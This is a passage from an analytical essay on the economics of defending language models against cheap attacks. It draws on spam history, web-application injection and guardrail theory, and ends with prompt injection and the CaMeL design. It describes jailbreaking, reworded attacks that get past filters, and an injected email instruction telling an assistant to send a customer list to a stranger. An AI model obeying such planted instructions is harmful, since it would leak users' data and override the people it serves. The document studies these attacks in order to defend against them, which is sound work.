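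This leaves out policy regret, which *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) proposed as a measure of how much better a player would have done with another strategy, given how the opponent would have reacted to it. The paper proves that a player who sees only the results of their own choices cannot always make policy regret negligible, but can when the opponent reacts only to recent moves. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) adds that a player can do well on the ordinary measure of regret but badly on policy regret.

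The theorem still holds despite this criticism. In the data centre example, the even split holds the attacker's return to 1 whichever route they pick, so the upper limit on their return against a reactive defender also approaches 1, even if they adapt. The theorem limits what attackers earn per dollar, but not how much the defender loses while learning.

### When attacks cost almost nothing

Barth and colleagues show that the highest cost per attack a fixed defence can guarantee is *B*/*W*. If *W* is much larger than the budget, attacks are cheap even under the best fixed defence, so matching that defence achieves little.

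Suppose a chatbot has two ways in, each with an attack surface of 500,000, and its developer has a budget of $10,000. The best fixed defence spends $5,000 on each, which makes an attack cost one cent. If a successful attack is worth $100, the return on attack is 10,000. A reactive defender who comes within 10% of the best fixed defence may leave the attacker with a return of 11,000. Either defender would need a budget of $100 million to bring the return down to 1.

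The defender in this example would learn quickly. Dividing the budget and both attack surfaces by 500,000 changes no costs and reduces *W* to 2, so the guarantee applies after about 28,000 attacks. At a cent each, those attacks would cost less than $300. Cheap attacks therefore needn't slow down learning, and can speed it up by giving the defender more to observe. However, the standard the defender learns to match is far below acceptable security.

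Copying makes matters worse here too, because the cost rule charges every attacker in full, even those who reuse someone else's jailbreak.

A large number of ways in does slow learning. With ten equal ways in and no other links, the guarantee of coming within 10% requires about 2.4 million attacks, and with a hundred it requires about 470 million.

If every attack opens a new way in with an attack surface of at least 1, then *W* is at least *T* after *T* attacks. The condition then requires *T* to be at least 84.5 × (1 + 1/*α*)² × *T*² × ln *T*, which is impossible for any *T* above one.

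The defence fails in this case. The reactive defender spends nothing on links that nobody has attacked, so every attack is free. Even a planner who knew all *T* ways in, each with an attack surface of 1, would do little better. Spreading the budget *B* over them would make each attack cost *B*/*T*, so an attacker could use all of them for a total of *B*.

Whether a reworded jailbreak counts as a new way in depends on how finely the defender divides jailbreaks into links. If each wording is a separate link, there are far too many to defend. If all jailbreaks share one link, the division is simple, but that link's attack surface is enormous. Only a class fix avoids this problem, because it makes a whole family of attacks expensive for modest spending by the defender.

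### Waiting to find the weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) make a different case for waiting. In their model, a defender faces a list of threats and can buy a defence against each one. The attacker knows what each threat costs to carry out and always uses the cheapest undefended one, provided it is profitable. The defender knows these costs only roughly, so buying defences in advance risks wasting money on threats nobody would have used, whereas an attack shows the defender which undefended threat is cheapest.

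Card fraud in Britain followed this pattern. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals changed methods faster than the banks had foreseen. They used cloned British cards in foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, and fraud that didn't require a physical card, such as online fraud, rose far above forecasts. Many banks then began issuing card readers that check PINs for online payments.

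Böhme and Moore consider a case with 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost an attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. They compare a defender who can buy defences only once with one who can add more after each attack.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance: defences bought | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences bought at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
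|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, the defender who can wait suffers more attacks but earns a return of 52.8% on security spending, compared with 31.2% for a defender with only one chance to choose defences. At higher uncertainty, the defender with one chance gives up because it cannot tell which defences are worth buying, while being able to respond later still makes defending worthwhile.

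These results depend on many of the threats being too expensive for attackers to find worth carrying out. With no uncertainty, the defender buys exactly the 11 defences that cover threats costing $25,000 or less, and the cost of the other 14 threats is enough to deter attackers.

If attacks cost almost nothing, all 25 threats are profitable, and blocking one sends the attacker to the next. The returns that Böhme and Moore report are consistent with each defence costing $1,000 a round, plus $100 for every pair of defences because they interfere with one another. At those prices, blocking all 25 threats costs $55,000 a round and prevents a loss of $25,000, so the defender does better to buy no defences and accept an attack every round. The same is true whenever more than 14 threats are profitable.

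Waiting then has little value, because the defender already knows that every open threat is worth attacking. But a single redesign that blocked all 25 threats for less than $25,000 a round would still be worth buying.

A company can rationally give up on defense even when that is bad for everyone else. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and they note that governments may need to step in when insecurity harms other people.

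### What a fixed guardrail cannot do

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, tries to prove that some harmful prompts will get past any fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that decide which prompts a language model may answer. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of mathematical rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

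The proof doesn't support that conclusion. It shows that no checker can prove a certain statement about the length of the computer programs that could print a particular prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without knowing how long those programs are. A filter that rejected every message would be useless, but it would stop every attack, so the claim can't be true of all guardrails.

It may still be true of useful ones, and other work supports that better in particular cases. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects and has to let ordinary prompts through. Under a common cryptographic assumption, they show that for some models no such filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones, because the model can do enough computation to uncover a disguised request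 and the filter can't.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct may be contrived. Their main result does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but running such a filter on every message would take a lot of computation, and its developer would have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study programs that rewrite prompts before a model reads them. They prove that if safe prompts pass through unchanged and similar prompts get similar rewrites, then at least one prompt on the borderline of acceptable harm also passes through unchanged. If harm rises steeply enough beyond the borderline, some clearly unsafe prompts get through too. The result doesn't cover most of the defences developers might want to use, including filters that refuse prompts outright, checks on the model's answers and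 changes to its training.

Proponents of deploying, observing and patching, such as Bullwinkel and colleagues, don't claim that it can stop every attack, so these results are not evidence against it. Vassilev even recommends searching for new harmful prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them.

### Guardrails that keep being updated

In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) take Vassilev's claim about fixed guardrails as given and ask what a defender can achieve by changing the guardrails after every round of testing.

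Suppose first that the number of possible attacks, *N*, is finite. Majumdar and Chavan assume that each unblocked attack has a probability of at least *ε* of appearing in each round, that the defender blocks every attack that appears, and that later updates never unblock it. The defender then eventually blocks every attack, and the expected number of rounds this takes is at most *N*/*ε*.

This can still take a very long time, depending mostly on how many attacks each fix blocks. Suppose there are a million possible attacks and the attacker tries one at random each round. If each fix blocks only the attack that prompted it, the defender needs about 14.4 million rounds on average to block them all. If the attacks fall into 100 equal families and each fix blocks a whole family, the average is about 519 rounds.

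The result for a growing set of attacks is weaker. New attacks can become possible as models accept longer conversations and gain access to more tools. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will eventually block each particular attack if its chance of appearing stays above some positive level, but there may never be a time when all attacks are blocked. For example, suppose a developer fixes one attack a day, oldest first, while two new ones appear each day. The developer eventually fixes every attack, but the backlog keeps growing by one a day.

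The assumption that fixes last is also strong, since further training can weaken earlier protections. Majumdar and Chavan suggest that developers keep a growing file of past attacks and harmless prompts. A new version of a filter would have to block every attack and let every harmless prompt through. The attacks would reveal fixes that had stopped working, and the harmless prompts would prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. Passing the test would not show that the filter stops attacks missing from the file.

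### The price of deterrence

Blocking every attack is more than a defender needs if attackers can be put off. Majumdar and Chavan treat deterrence as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. They build on Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, whose attacker buys a number of attempts at a fixed price each and gains *G* if at least one succeeds. If an attempt costs *c*, a profit-seeking attacker stays away only when the chance of success per attempt is no more than

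1 − exp(−*c*/*G*)

When attempts are cheap, this is very close to *c*/*G*. If an attempt costs one cent and the gain is $1,000, as in the starting case of the earlier example, it is again about one in 100,000. Ebel and Mitra's formulas also give the attacker's best choice when attempts succeed more often than that.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts the attacker buys | Total cost | Chance of at least one success |
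|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 688 | $7 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | $46 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | $230 | 90% |
| Just under 1 in 100,000 | 0 | $0 | 0% |

Suppose a defender cuts the success rate of each attempt from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a large improvement by the usual measure. The attacker still gets in nine times out of ten, because repeated attempts are cheap. Another tenfold cut stops the attacks altogether. We therefore can't infer much about a defender's safety from a falling attack success rate unless we also know the price of an attempt and the value of a success. If attempts become free, the defender is safe only when the success rate is zero.

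The attacker in Majumdar and Chavan's game decides how much effort to put into searching and pays for all of it up front, however long the search then takes. The attacker and the defender race to find a flaw. If the attacker wins, the flaw stays usable until the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*

where *m* is the defender's rate of finding flaws, *μ* is the rate of repair after a break-in, *v* is what the attacker gains per unit of time inside, *r* is how productive the attacker's searching is, and *c* is now the cost of a unit of search effort. If searching becomes ten times cheaper, the defender has to make the product of the two rates ten times larger, for example by finding and repairing flaws slightly more than three times as fast. As the cost of searching approaches zero, the speed required grows without limit.

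Deterrence may also not be worth its cost. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's examples, which uses illustrative values, the defender does best by deterring attacks if a unit of search effort costs 0.6 or more. When it costs 0.125, the defender does best by spending nothing extra on finding flaws and making repairs 2.4 times faster than at the start. The attacker still breaks in about 73% of the time, but the attacker's expected time inside is 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender who can invest only in finding flaws, and the defender's total cost falls from 6.57 to 4.10.

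Responding quickly is therefore worthwhile even when attacks are too cheap to deter, provided that the harm builds up over time. That condition fits reasonably well for an intruder who quietly reads a company's email through its assistant, but not for a person who jailbreaks a model to get one set of dangerous instructions, because fixing the model an hour later can't take the instructions back.

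## The record of spam

Email is the longest field test of defence against attacks made of text that costs almost nothing to send. Spammers have been rewording their messages for about thirty years, while defenders have watched what arrives and changed their filters. If deploying, observing and patching can work against such attacks, it should have worked here. It largely has, but much of the success comes from measures that have little to do with a message's content.

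### What a spammer earned

For years nobody outside the business knew how well spam paid, because nobody had measured how many messages it took to make a sale. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a botnet, which is a network of other people's computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Storm's operators sent orders from a few central servers, through intermediary machines, to the "workers" that sent the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight of their own machines, which became intermediaries, and edited the orders that passed through them.

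The workers then sent the same spam to the same people as before, but the links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One copy, of an online pharmacy, showed an error message when a visitor tried to pay. The researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

| Pharmacy campaign, 26 days | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
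| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

There was one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders came to $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. With so few sales, chance alone could have moved that figure by a third in either direction.

Online pharmacies typically paid spammers a commission of 40% to 50%, which would have left the spammer less than $4 per million messages. Spammers for hire charged about $80 per million, so anyone who paid that price would have had a return on attack of about 0.05. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the campaign themselves, using machines they had already stolen. The researchers' sample covered about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have taken in $9,500 on an active day, or about $3.5 million a year if it never stopped. The researchers thought the profit margin might be thin enough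 for new defences to threaten it.

The large email providers were already blocking nearly all of this spam. The researchers added their own test accounts to Storm's mailing lists, and of every million pharmacy messages, only about 68 reached the inbox at Gmail, 17 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Yet every million messages sent produced about 30 visits to the site. If all mailboxes had been as well protected as Gmail's, nearly half the people who saw the advertisement would have had to click on it, which is hard to believe. Most of the visitors probably had weaker filters, and Storm's business depended on them.

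### The contest over wording

Early filters looked for suspicious words. Statistical filters improved on them by using mail that people had sorted to learn how much more common each word was in spam than in legitimate messages. Spammers responded by disguising telltale words and adding innocent ones.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer makes the easiest change that gets a message through, and the filter's designer plans for that change in advance. The resulting filter did much better than an ordinary one in experiments, but it relied on knowing how much effort each change took. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) found that a spammer with no access to the filter could get half of the blocked spam past it by adding 150 innocent words or fewer. A spammer who could test messages on the filter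 needed only about 30 words.

Filters recover by retraining on the messages that people report as spam. They then treat the words that spammers have been adding as weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. Spammers respond by changing the words again. They can also send more messages, and Kanich and colleagues say that filtering pushed them to do both. In the terms used earlier, defenders reduced *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and spammers raised *N*, the number of attempts.

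Stein, Chen and Mangla (2011), in *Facebook Immune System*, give an unusually clear account of how to run this contest. They divide it into a cycle of four phases:

- **Attack:** the messages get through and nobody has noticed.
- **Detect:** Facebook has noticed, but is still preparing a response.
- **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker hasn't yet realised.
- **Mutate:** the attacker is working on a way around it.

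The attacker profits during Attack and Detect, so Facebook tries to make those phases shorter and the other two longer. For example, suppose an attacker earns $100 an hour while messages get through and pays $300 to rework the attack each time Facebook blocks it.

| | Hours earning | Hours blocked | Profit per cycle | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 10 | $700 | $35 |
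| Attacker takes longer to recover | 10 | 90 | $700 | $7 |
| Facebook responds faster | 3 | 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Same, but reworking costs $10 | 3 | 10 | $290 | $22 |

This calculation doesn't include the price of sending a message. A fast enough response can make even free messages unprofitable if the attacker has to spend real money to start again. If the attacker only has to reword the message, the last row applies and the attack is profitable.

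Stein and colleagues therefore look for features of an attack that are hard to change. In one case, phishers, who trick people into revealing their passwords, were using hijacked accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines. Facebook filtered those messages, and the phishers added stray punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then began using spam reports from users and the network addresses of the senders. The phishers could change punctuation easily, but to change addresses they had to get hold of botnets and proxy networks around the world.

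Facebook also hid its responses. A suspected phisher could still see their own messages on the site, but the intended victims could not, so the phisher took longer to realise something was wrong. Facebook also put speed ahead of accuracy. Stein and colleagues would rather have a filter with 2% false positives today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. In a phishing attack they describe, the system detected the attack in the eighth hour, and by then the attackers had been using each stolen account to steal more.

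This is good evidence that a company can run the cycle quickly while checking 25 billion actions a day. It is weaker evidence that the cycle made attacks unprofitable. All three authors worked at Facebook, and they do not report what an attack cost before and after their changes. They also say the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A later Facebook system for finding abusive accounts, which Xu, Goossen and colleagues describe in *Deep Entity Classification*, still needed features that were hard for attackers to manipulate.

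### Costs outside the text

Mail providers use sender reputation much as Facebook uses network addresses. They track the record of each machine and domain that sends email, and reject or distrust messages from those with a bad one, however cleverly the messages are written. Kanich and colleagues checked Storm's workers against one widely used blacklist. Of the 40,864 machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on it at some point, and most of those were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders. Machines listed later were typically added within an hour and a half.

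Reputation works better with authentication, which lets the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names. This stops spammers from using a bank's reputation, but it doesn't show that a sender is honest, since spammers can register domains too.

Defenders also targeted the botnets. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers controlled several large botnets. Spam worldwide fell by more than half almost overnight, then climbed back over the following months as the spammers found other hosts.

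In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for something spammers would find harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam, traced the websites selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software, and placed more than 100 orders to see which banks took the money.

| What the seller needs | Largest suppliers | Getting a replacement |
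|---|---|---|
| Web address | One company registered almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 each in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | Cheap and available on demand |
| Card payments | Three banks handled over 95% of the goods | Days or weeks for each new account |

The researchers kept ordering for another four months. Many sellers changed banks during that time, but only one of the banks was new to the study. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse these payments. Investigators could identify a seller's new bank with a test purchase faster than the seller could arrange another one, so defenders, unusually, would be able to act faster and at lower cost than their opponents. A follow-up study, *Priceless* (2012), examined cases in which brand owners and card networks had pressured the banks, and found that this could seriously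 disrupt the sellers.

Like the bookshop's verified payment card, but on a larger scale, this works however persuasive the spam is and however many messages get through. But it only works against people who are selling something. Storm also sent fake electronic postcards that tricked people into infecting their own computers. About one in 229,000 of those messages succeeded, some 54 times the pharmacy's rate, and each success gave Storm another machine without involving a bank.

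### Charging for each message

A more direct approach is to require computation to send each message. In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making the sender's computer solve a puzzle for every email. The puzzle would take a while to solve, but the recipient could check the answer almost instantly. An ordinary person would hardly notice the delay, while a spammer would need an enormous amount of computing power.

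Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004). They estimated that a spammer's computer costs about $1 a day to own and run, and assumed that the spammer wants $1 a day in profit from it. They also expected that the price of spam could return to a past high of 0.1 cents per message as spam became scarcer. At that price, the spammer needs to send 2,000 messages a day from each computer, so each puzzle has to take at least 43 seconds to prevent this.

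The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. Spammers would buy machines that solve the puzzles up to four times faster than some ordinary people's, so a limit of 2,000 messages a day could fall to 500 on the slower machines, only about eight times average use.

Limiting spam is harder if spammers use hijacked computers. With a million of them, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail means holding each machine to 250 messages a day, which requires nearly six minutes of computing per message. In an earlier version of their paper, Laurie and Clayton tested similar limits on a day's records from a British internet provider. A limit of 1,750 messages a day would have stopped 0.13% of customers from sending all their legitimate mail, and a limit of 250 would have stopped 1.56%. Many people switch on their computers only when they want to send something,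 so the equivalent hourly limits would have hindered more customers, 1% and 13% respectively.

Storm's accounts suggest that the part of this argument about bought computers was too pessimistic. A price of 0.1 cents per message is $1,000 per million messages, but Storm's pharmacy spam earned the spammer less than $4 per million. At that rate, a puzzle lasting about a third of a second would have made the spam unprofitable to send from a computer that costs $1 a day.

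The part about stolen computers holds up much better. Levchenko and colleagues cite prices of between half a cent and 20 cents for an infected machine, and its owner pays for the electricity. Dwork herself came to agree that hijacked machines made the idea unusable, according to an article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure. Clayton was still making the point in 2018, when he wrote that such a scheme would only ever "freeze out low profit-margin spam" (quoted in Horsfall, 2018, *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*).

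Camp and Liu tried to make the idea work by combining puzzles with sender reputation, since a machine that suddenly starts sending email is very probably sending spam. Established senders then have less work to do, but much of the protection comes from reputation rather than the puzzles. A developer who charged more for each message to a language model would face the same difficulty, because honest customers would pay the full increase while some attackers would avoid it by using stolen accounts.

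### Who pays, and how things stand

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore did at least $100 of harm for every dollar it brought in. They add that the harm would have been much greater if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology. Email's defenders have achieved roughly acceptable security for ordinary users, but they have to keep paying for it.

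Spam hasn't gone away. The security company Kaspersky classed 47% of the world's email as spam in 2024, about the same as in the previous few years. Most people see very little of it. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. Even at that rate, up to 15 million a day would get through, and the real number could be higher because a provider can only count the spam it eventually recognises.

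Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced authentication rules for bulk mail to Outlook in May 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after its rules took effect. That drop shows that senders complied, but it doesn't measure how much spam fell.

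AI has made rewording spam almost free. Working with university researchers, the email security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote about 51% of the spam it examined from April 2025. This should make filters that rely on wording less effective, which is a good reason to rely on other signals.

The expensive failures come from attacks such as business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and persuades an employee to send a payment. The FBI received 21,442 complaints about it in 2024, with reported losses of $2.77 billion, or about $129,000 per complaint. That total is nearly 14 times Rao and Reiley's estimate of what the whole spam industry earned in a year. A fraudster may send only a few messages, so filters have no bulk mailing to detect. The messages may use ordinary business language, and some come from a colleague's hijacked account, which has an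 excellent sender reputation.

### The five conditions

Learning through deployment requires defenders to notice attacks. Mass spam is easy to notice because millions of people receive it, recognise it and can report it with one click. Attackers also file false reports, so Facebook tracked how reliable each reporter was and limited how many reports each could make. Targeted fraud often goes unnoticed, because the victim may not realise what has happened until the money is gone.

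A fix can stop more than the attack that led to it, depending on what it targets. Blocking a phrase achieves little, but blocking a machine stops everything it sends, including messages the spammer hasn't written yet. Closing a merchant account can hurt every campaign that uses it.

The supply of flaws has not meaningfully shrunk. Spammers can always find another way to word an advertisement, and after three decades nearly half of all email is still spam. Email became tolerable anyway, which is probably the most encouraging part of this record for AI developers, because it means defenders can sometimes succeed even when the supply of flaws doesn't shrink. But email's defenders did so by making attackers pay for things other than the wording of their messages.

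Attacking became unprofitable for only some spammers. At 2008 prices, newcomers who rented a botnet to advertise Storm's pharmacy would have lost nearly everything they spent, while Storm's owners apparently earned enough to continue. Filters reduced sales per million messages, and blacklists and banks raised spammers' other costs. Nobody has cleanly separated these effects, so we can't say how much of the improvement came from the cycle of observing and patching.

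Losses from ordinary spam are bearable in the meantime, because a message the filter misses usually wastes only a few seconds of its reader's time, but business email compromise often causes losses that are too large to bear.

### Where a language model differs

At one sale per 12.4 million messages, a spammer has to send enough messages to be conspicuous to earn anything. A filter that stops 99.9% of the messages also stops about 99.9% of the sales, which could ruin the spammer. Someone trying to jailbreak a model may need only one success and, as in Ebel and Mitra's model, can make thousands of cheap attempts, so an equally effective filter might delay them only slightly.

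Attacks on AI models also give the attacker more feedback, and the defender less, than spam does. A spammer can't easily tell whether a message reached a stranger's inbox, but the stranger can see the spam and report it. A jailbreaker sees the model's answer at once and has no reason to report it, and the victim of a prompt injection may never see the attacker's text. OpenAI has compared prompt injection with scams, but prompt injection is harder to catch in this respect, because the target of a scam can read the scammer's message.

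A missed attack can also do far more damage than a missed advertisement, although that alone doesn't make people attempt one. An assistant that can only summarise email might produce a bad summary, but one that can make payments could repeat the losses of business email compromise without any employee being fooled. The potential damage limits how a defender can learn. Stein and colleagues describe withholding a new defence from a small group of users to measure how well it works for everyone else. That is reasonable when those users might receive a few unwanted friend requests, but not when they could lose their savings.

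Some attacks on models look like spam. If someone sends the same hidden instruction to a million inboxes, the mail provider can detect the bulk mailing and block the sender before any assistant opens the message. A developer can likewise suspend an account that keeps trying jailbreaks, which helps as long as new accounts are hard to get. Reputation is much less useful when an assistant browses the web, because a respectable site may carry reviews and comments that anyone could have written.

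## The record of web applications, and whether its cure works for language models

Spammers never ran out of new wordings, and email's defenders succeeded mainly by making other parts of spamming expensive. Attacks on web applications were also made of text and just as cheap, but developers came closer to a cure by redesigning their software so that a whole kind of attack fails however the attacker words it.

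### How text becomes a command

Suppose the bookshop's website keeps its orders in a database. Most databases take commands in a language called SQL. When customer number 17 asks to see past orders, the website sends the database this command:

`SELECT title FROM orders WHERE customer = 17`

The website builds the command by adding whatever the customer typed to a fixed piece of text. Someone who types 17 followed by a few words of SQL meaning "or any other customer" will get everybody's orders. This attack, called SQL injection, works because nothing in the command marks which words came from the shop and which came from the visitor.

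Cross-site scripting does the same thing to a browser. Suppose the shop lets customers post reviews, and a customer posts one containing a small program. If the website copies the review unchanged into its page, every visitor's browser runs the program as though the shop had written it. The program can do whatever the visitor could do on the site, such as opening their order history.

Attempts to attack web applications also cost almost nothing. Suppose an attacker's software looks for a flaw by sending 100 requests to each of a million websites, at $10 per million requests. The search costs $1,000. If one site in a thousand has the flaw, the attacker finds 1,000 vulnerable sites for $1 each. In 2008, automated attacks of this kind planted malicious code on hundreds of thousands of web pages.

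### Blocking known attacks

One response is to reject requests that look like attacks. Many companies do this by putting a web application firewall in front of their site. The firewall compares each request with a list of suspicious patterns, and its maker adds a pattern to the list when somebody discovers a new attack.

Attackers have repeatedly evaded these lists because a database accepts many spellings of the same command and the list has to cover them all. In 2022, researchers at the security company Claroty found that firewalls from five major vendors missed SQL injection attacks written in a data format that databases had supported for years. The vendors then updated their products to detect the format, which was a fairly broad instance fix.

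Longer lists also produce more false positives. If the bookshop sells SQL textbooks, a customer whose review quotes a command can look like an attacker. Firewalls are still worth having, because they let a site's owner block a known attack within hours while waiting for a proper repair. But until the flaw is repaired, an attacker can still exploit it by finding a spelling that isn't on the list.

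### Removing the confusion

The class fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's text separately:

`SELECT title FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

The database interprets the command before it fills the gap, so it treats anything the visitor typed as a value to look up. The attacker's extra words match no customer number, and the attack fails. The developer doesn't need to know what attackers might type. The equivalent for cross-site scripting is automatic escaping, in which the website converts characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes that the browser only displays. The malicious review then appears as odd-looking text.

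These fixes work only where developers use them. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an account by Google's security engineers, says that a large web application can have hundreds of places where outside text might run as code, and that one omission can compromise the whole application. The developer who displays a review may not know whether a colleague's code made it safe when the shop stored it. Google found that training did not solve this, because even experienced developers who understand the flaw sometimes make mistakes. Testing and code review found only a fraction of those mistakes.

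Google therefore made the mistake very hard to commit. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains how this works for SQL. Instead of ordinary text, Google's database functions accept only a special type called TrustedSqlString. Developers can build a TrustedSqlString only from trustworthy pieces, such as text fixed in the program's source code. If a developer tries to insert text a visitor typed into one, the program won't compile, so it never reaches the public. A team of experts must approve any exceptions.

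About ten years before the account appeared, Google typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large application, such as Gmail. After the change, the total across all the applications built on its safe frameworks was in the low single digits. Nobody had ever reported a cross-site scripting flaw in the web version of Google Photos. SQL injection was "essentially a nonissue" in Google's internal code. A small team maintains the tools for many thousands of developers.

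Google is reporting on its own work, and there is no comparison group. Google can also impose tools on its developers in a way that most makers of web software can't. But the drop is very large, and we know why the redesign should cause it. At least some of the remaining risk comes from old components that Google hasn't yet converted, as we would expect if the redesign caused the drop.

A class fix can also protect a defender when attempts are free. Ebel and Mitra's model implied that the defender is then safe only if the success rate is zero. Better filters can't realistically achieve that, but parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

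### Where the flaws persist

Outside companies like Google, these flaws are still common. MITRE, an American non-profit, ranks the most dangerous software weaknesses each year by how often people report them and how severe they are. Cross-site scripting and SQL injection ranked second and third in 2023, and first and second in 2025. OWASP, a web security foundation, put injection attacks of all kinds fifth in its 2025 ranking of web application risks, down from third in 2021.

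In May 2023, a criminal group called Cl0p used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a program that companies use to transfer files, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations around the world. MOVEit's maker issued a patch within days of learning about the attacks, but Cl0p had already copied much of the data.

The following March, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued an alert urging software makers to eliminate SQL injection, a flaw that had been publicly known for about 25 years. They recommended parameterised queries and warned that cleaning up suspicious input is brittle and hard to do consistently.

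### What deployment taught

Developers did not need years of attacks to discover the cure for SQL injection, because database software already supported parameterised queries when people first described the attack publicly in the 1990s. Attacks still peaked around 2010, and victims that decade included Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

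The industry learned from those breaches that SQL injection mattered more than many other theoretical flaws, and that telling developers to be careful was not enough. Framework makers responded by making the safe method the default, and this redesign solved the problem that deployment had revealed. Patching each flaw as it turned up protected individual sites but did not slow the rate at which developers added new flaws.

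This supports a weaker version of the case for learning from deployment. AI developers can reasonably expect to learn from real attacks which weaknesses matter most. But the web's record gives them no reason to expect that patching those weaknesses one by one will be enough. It also suggests that the learning can take a decade or more, while other people bear the losses.

### Whether a model has a boundary to enforce

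Prompt injection looks like the same problem. A language model receives its user's request and a stranger's email as one stretch of text, and may follow instructions in either. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, saw the resemblance and found it worrying. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and cross-site scripting but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". A defence that stopped 99% of attacks would not satisfy him, since somebody would eventually find an attack that got through. He also pointed out that each new version of a model might read the same text differently, so developers would have to rebuild their defences.

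Three years later, in December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre developed the argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The agency warned that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure is on its way. A database handles commands and values differently, and a parameterised query enforces that distinction. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the tokens so far. Developers can train it to give some text more weight, or mark which parts are data, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying system doesn't have.

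David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. Engineers can usually fix such a program, but he thinks the confusion in language models may never go away completely. He is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

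The argument is persuasive about the model itself, but it doesn't show that every system containing a model must be insecure, and David C doesn't claim that it does. Telephone companies faced a similar problem when callers learned to forge the control tones that shared a channel with their voices. The companies eventually moved the controls to a separate channel. David C recommends something similar for language models: safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, regardless of the text its model receives.

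### A boundary outside the model

CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, divides an assistant's work between two models and a conventional program. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on an idea Willison published in 2023.

Suppose the bookshop's manager asks the assistant to read a publisher's latest email and send a list of the new novels to Maria, a colleague. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

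1. A planning model reads the manager's request, but not the email. It writes a short computer program that fetches the email, extracts the titles of the novels and sends them to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the titles. This model is quarantined, meaning that it can't send messages or use any other tools.
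4. Before anything goes to Maria, the interpreter checks the message against security rules.

The email might contain a hidden instruction for the assistant to send the shop's customer list to a stranger. The quarantined model may be fooled by the instruction, but it can't send anything, and the planning model never receives the instruction. The program has no step that sends a customer list, and the email can't add one.

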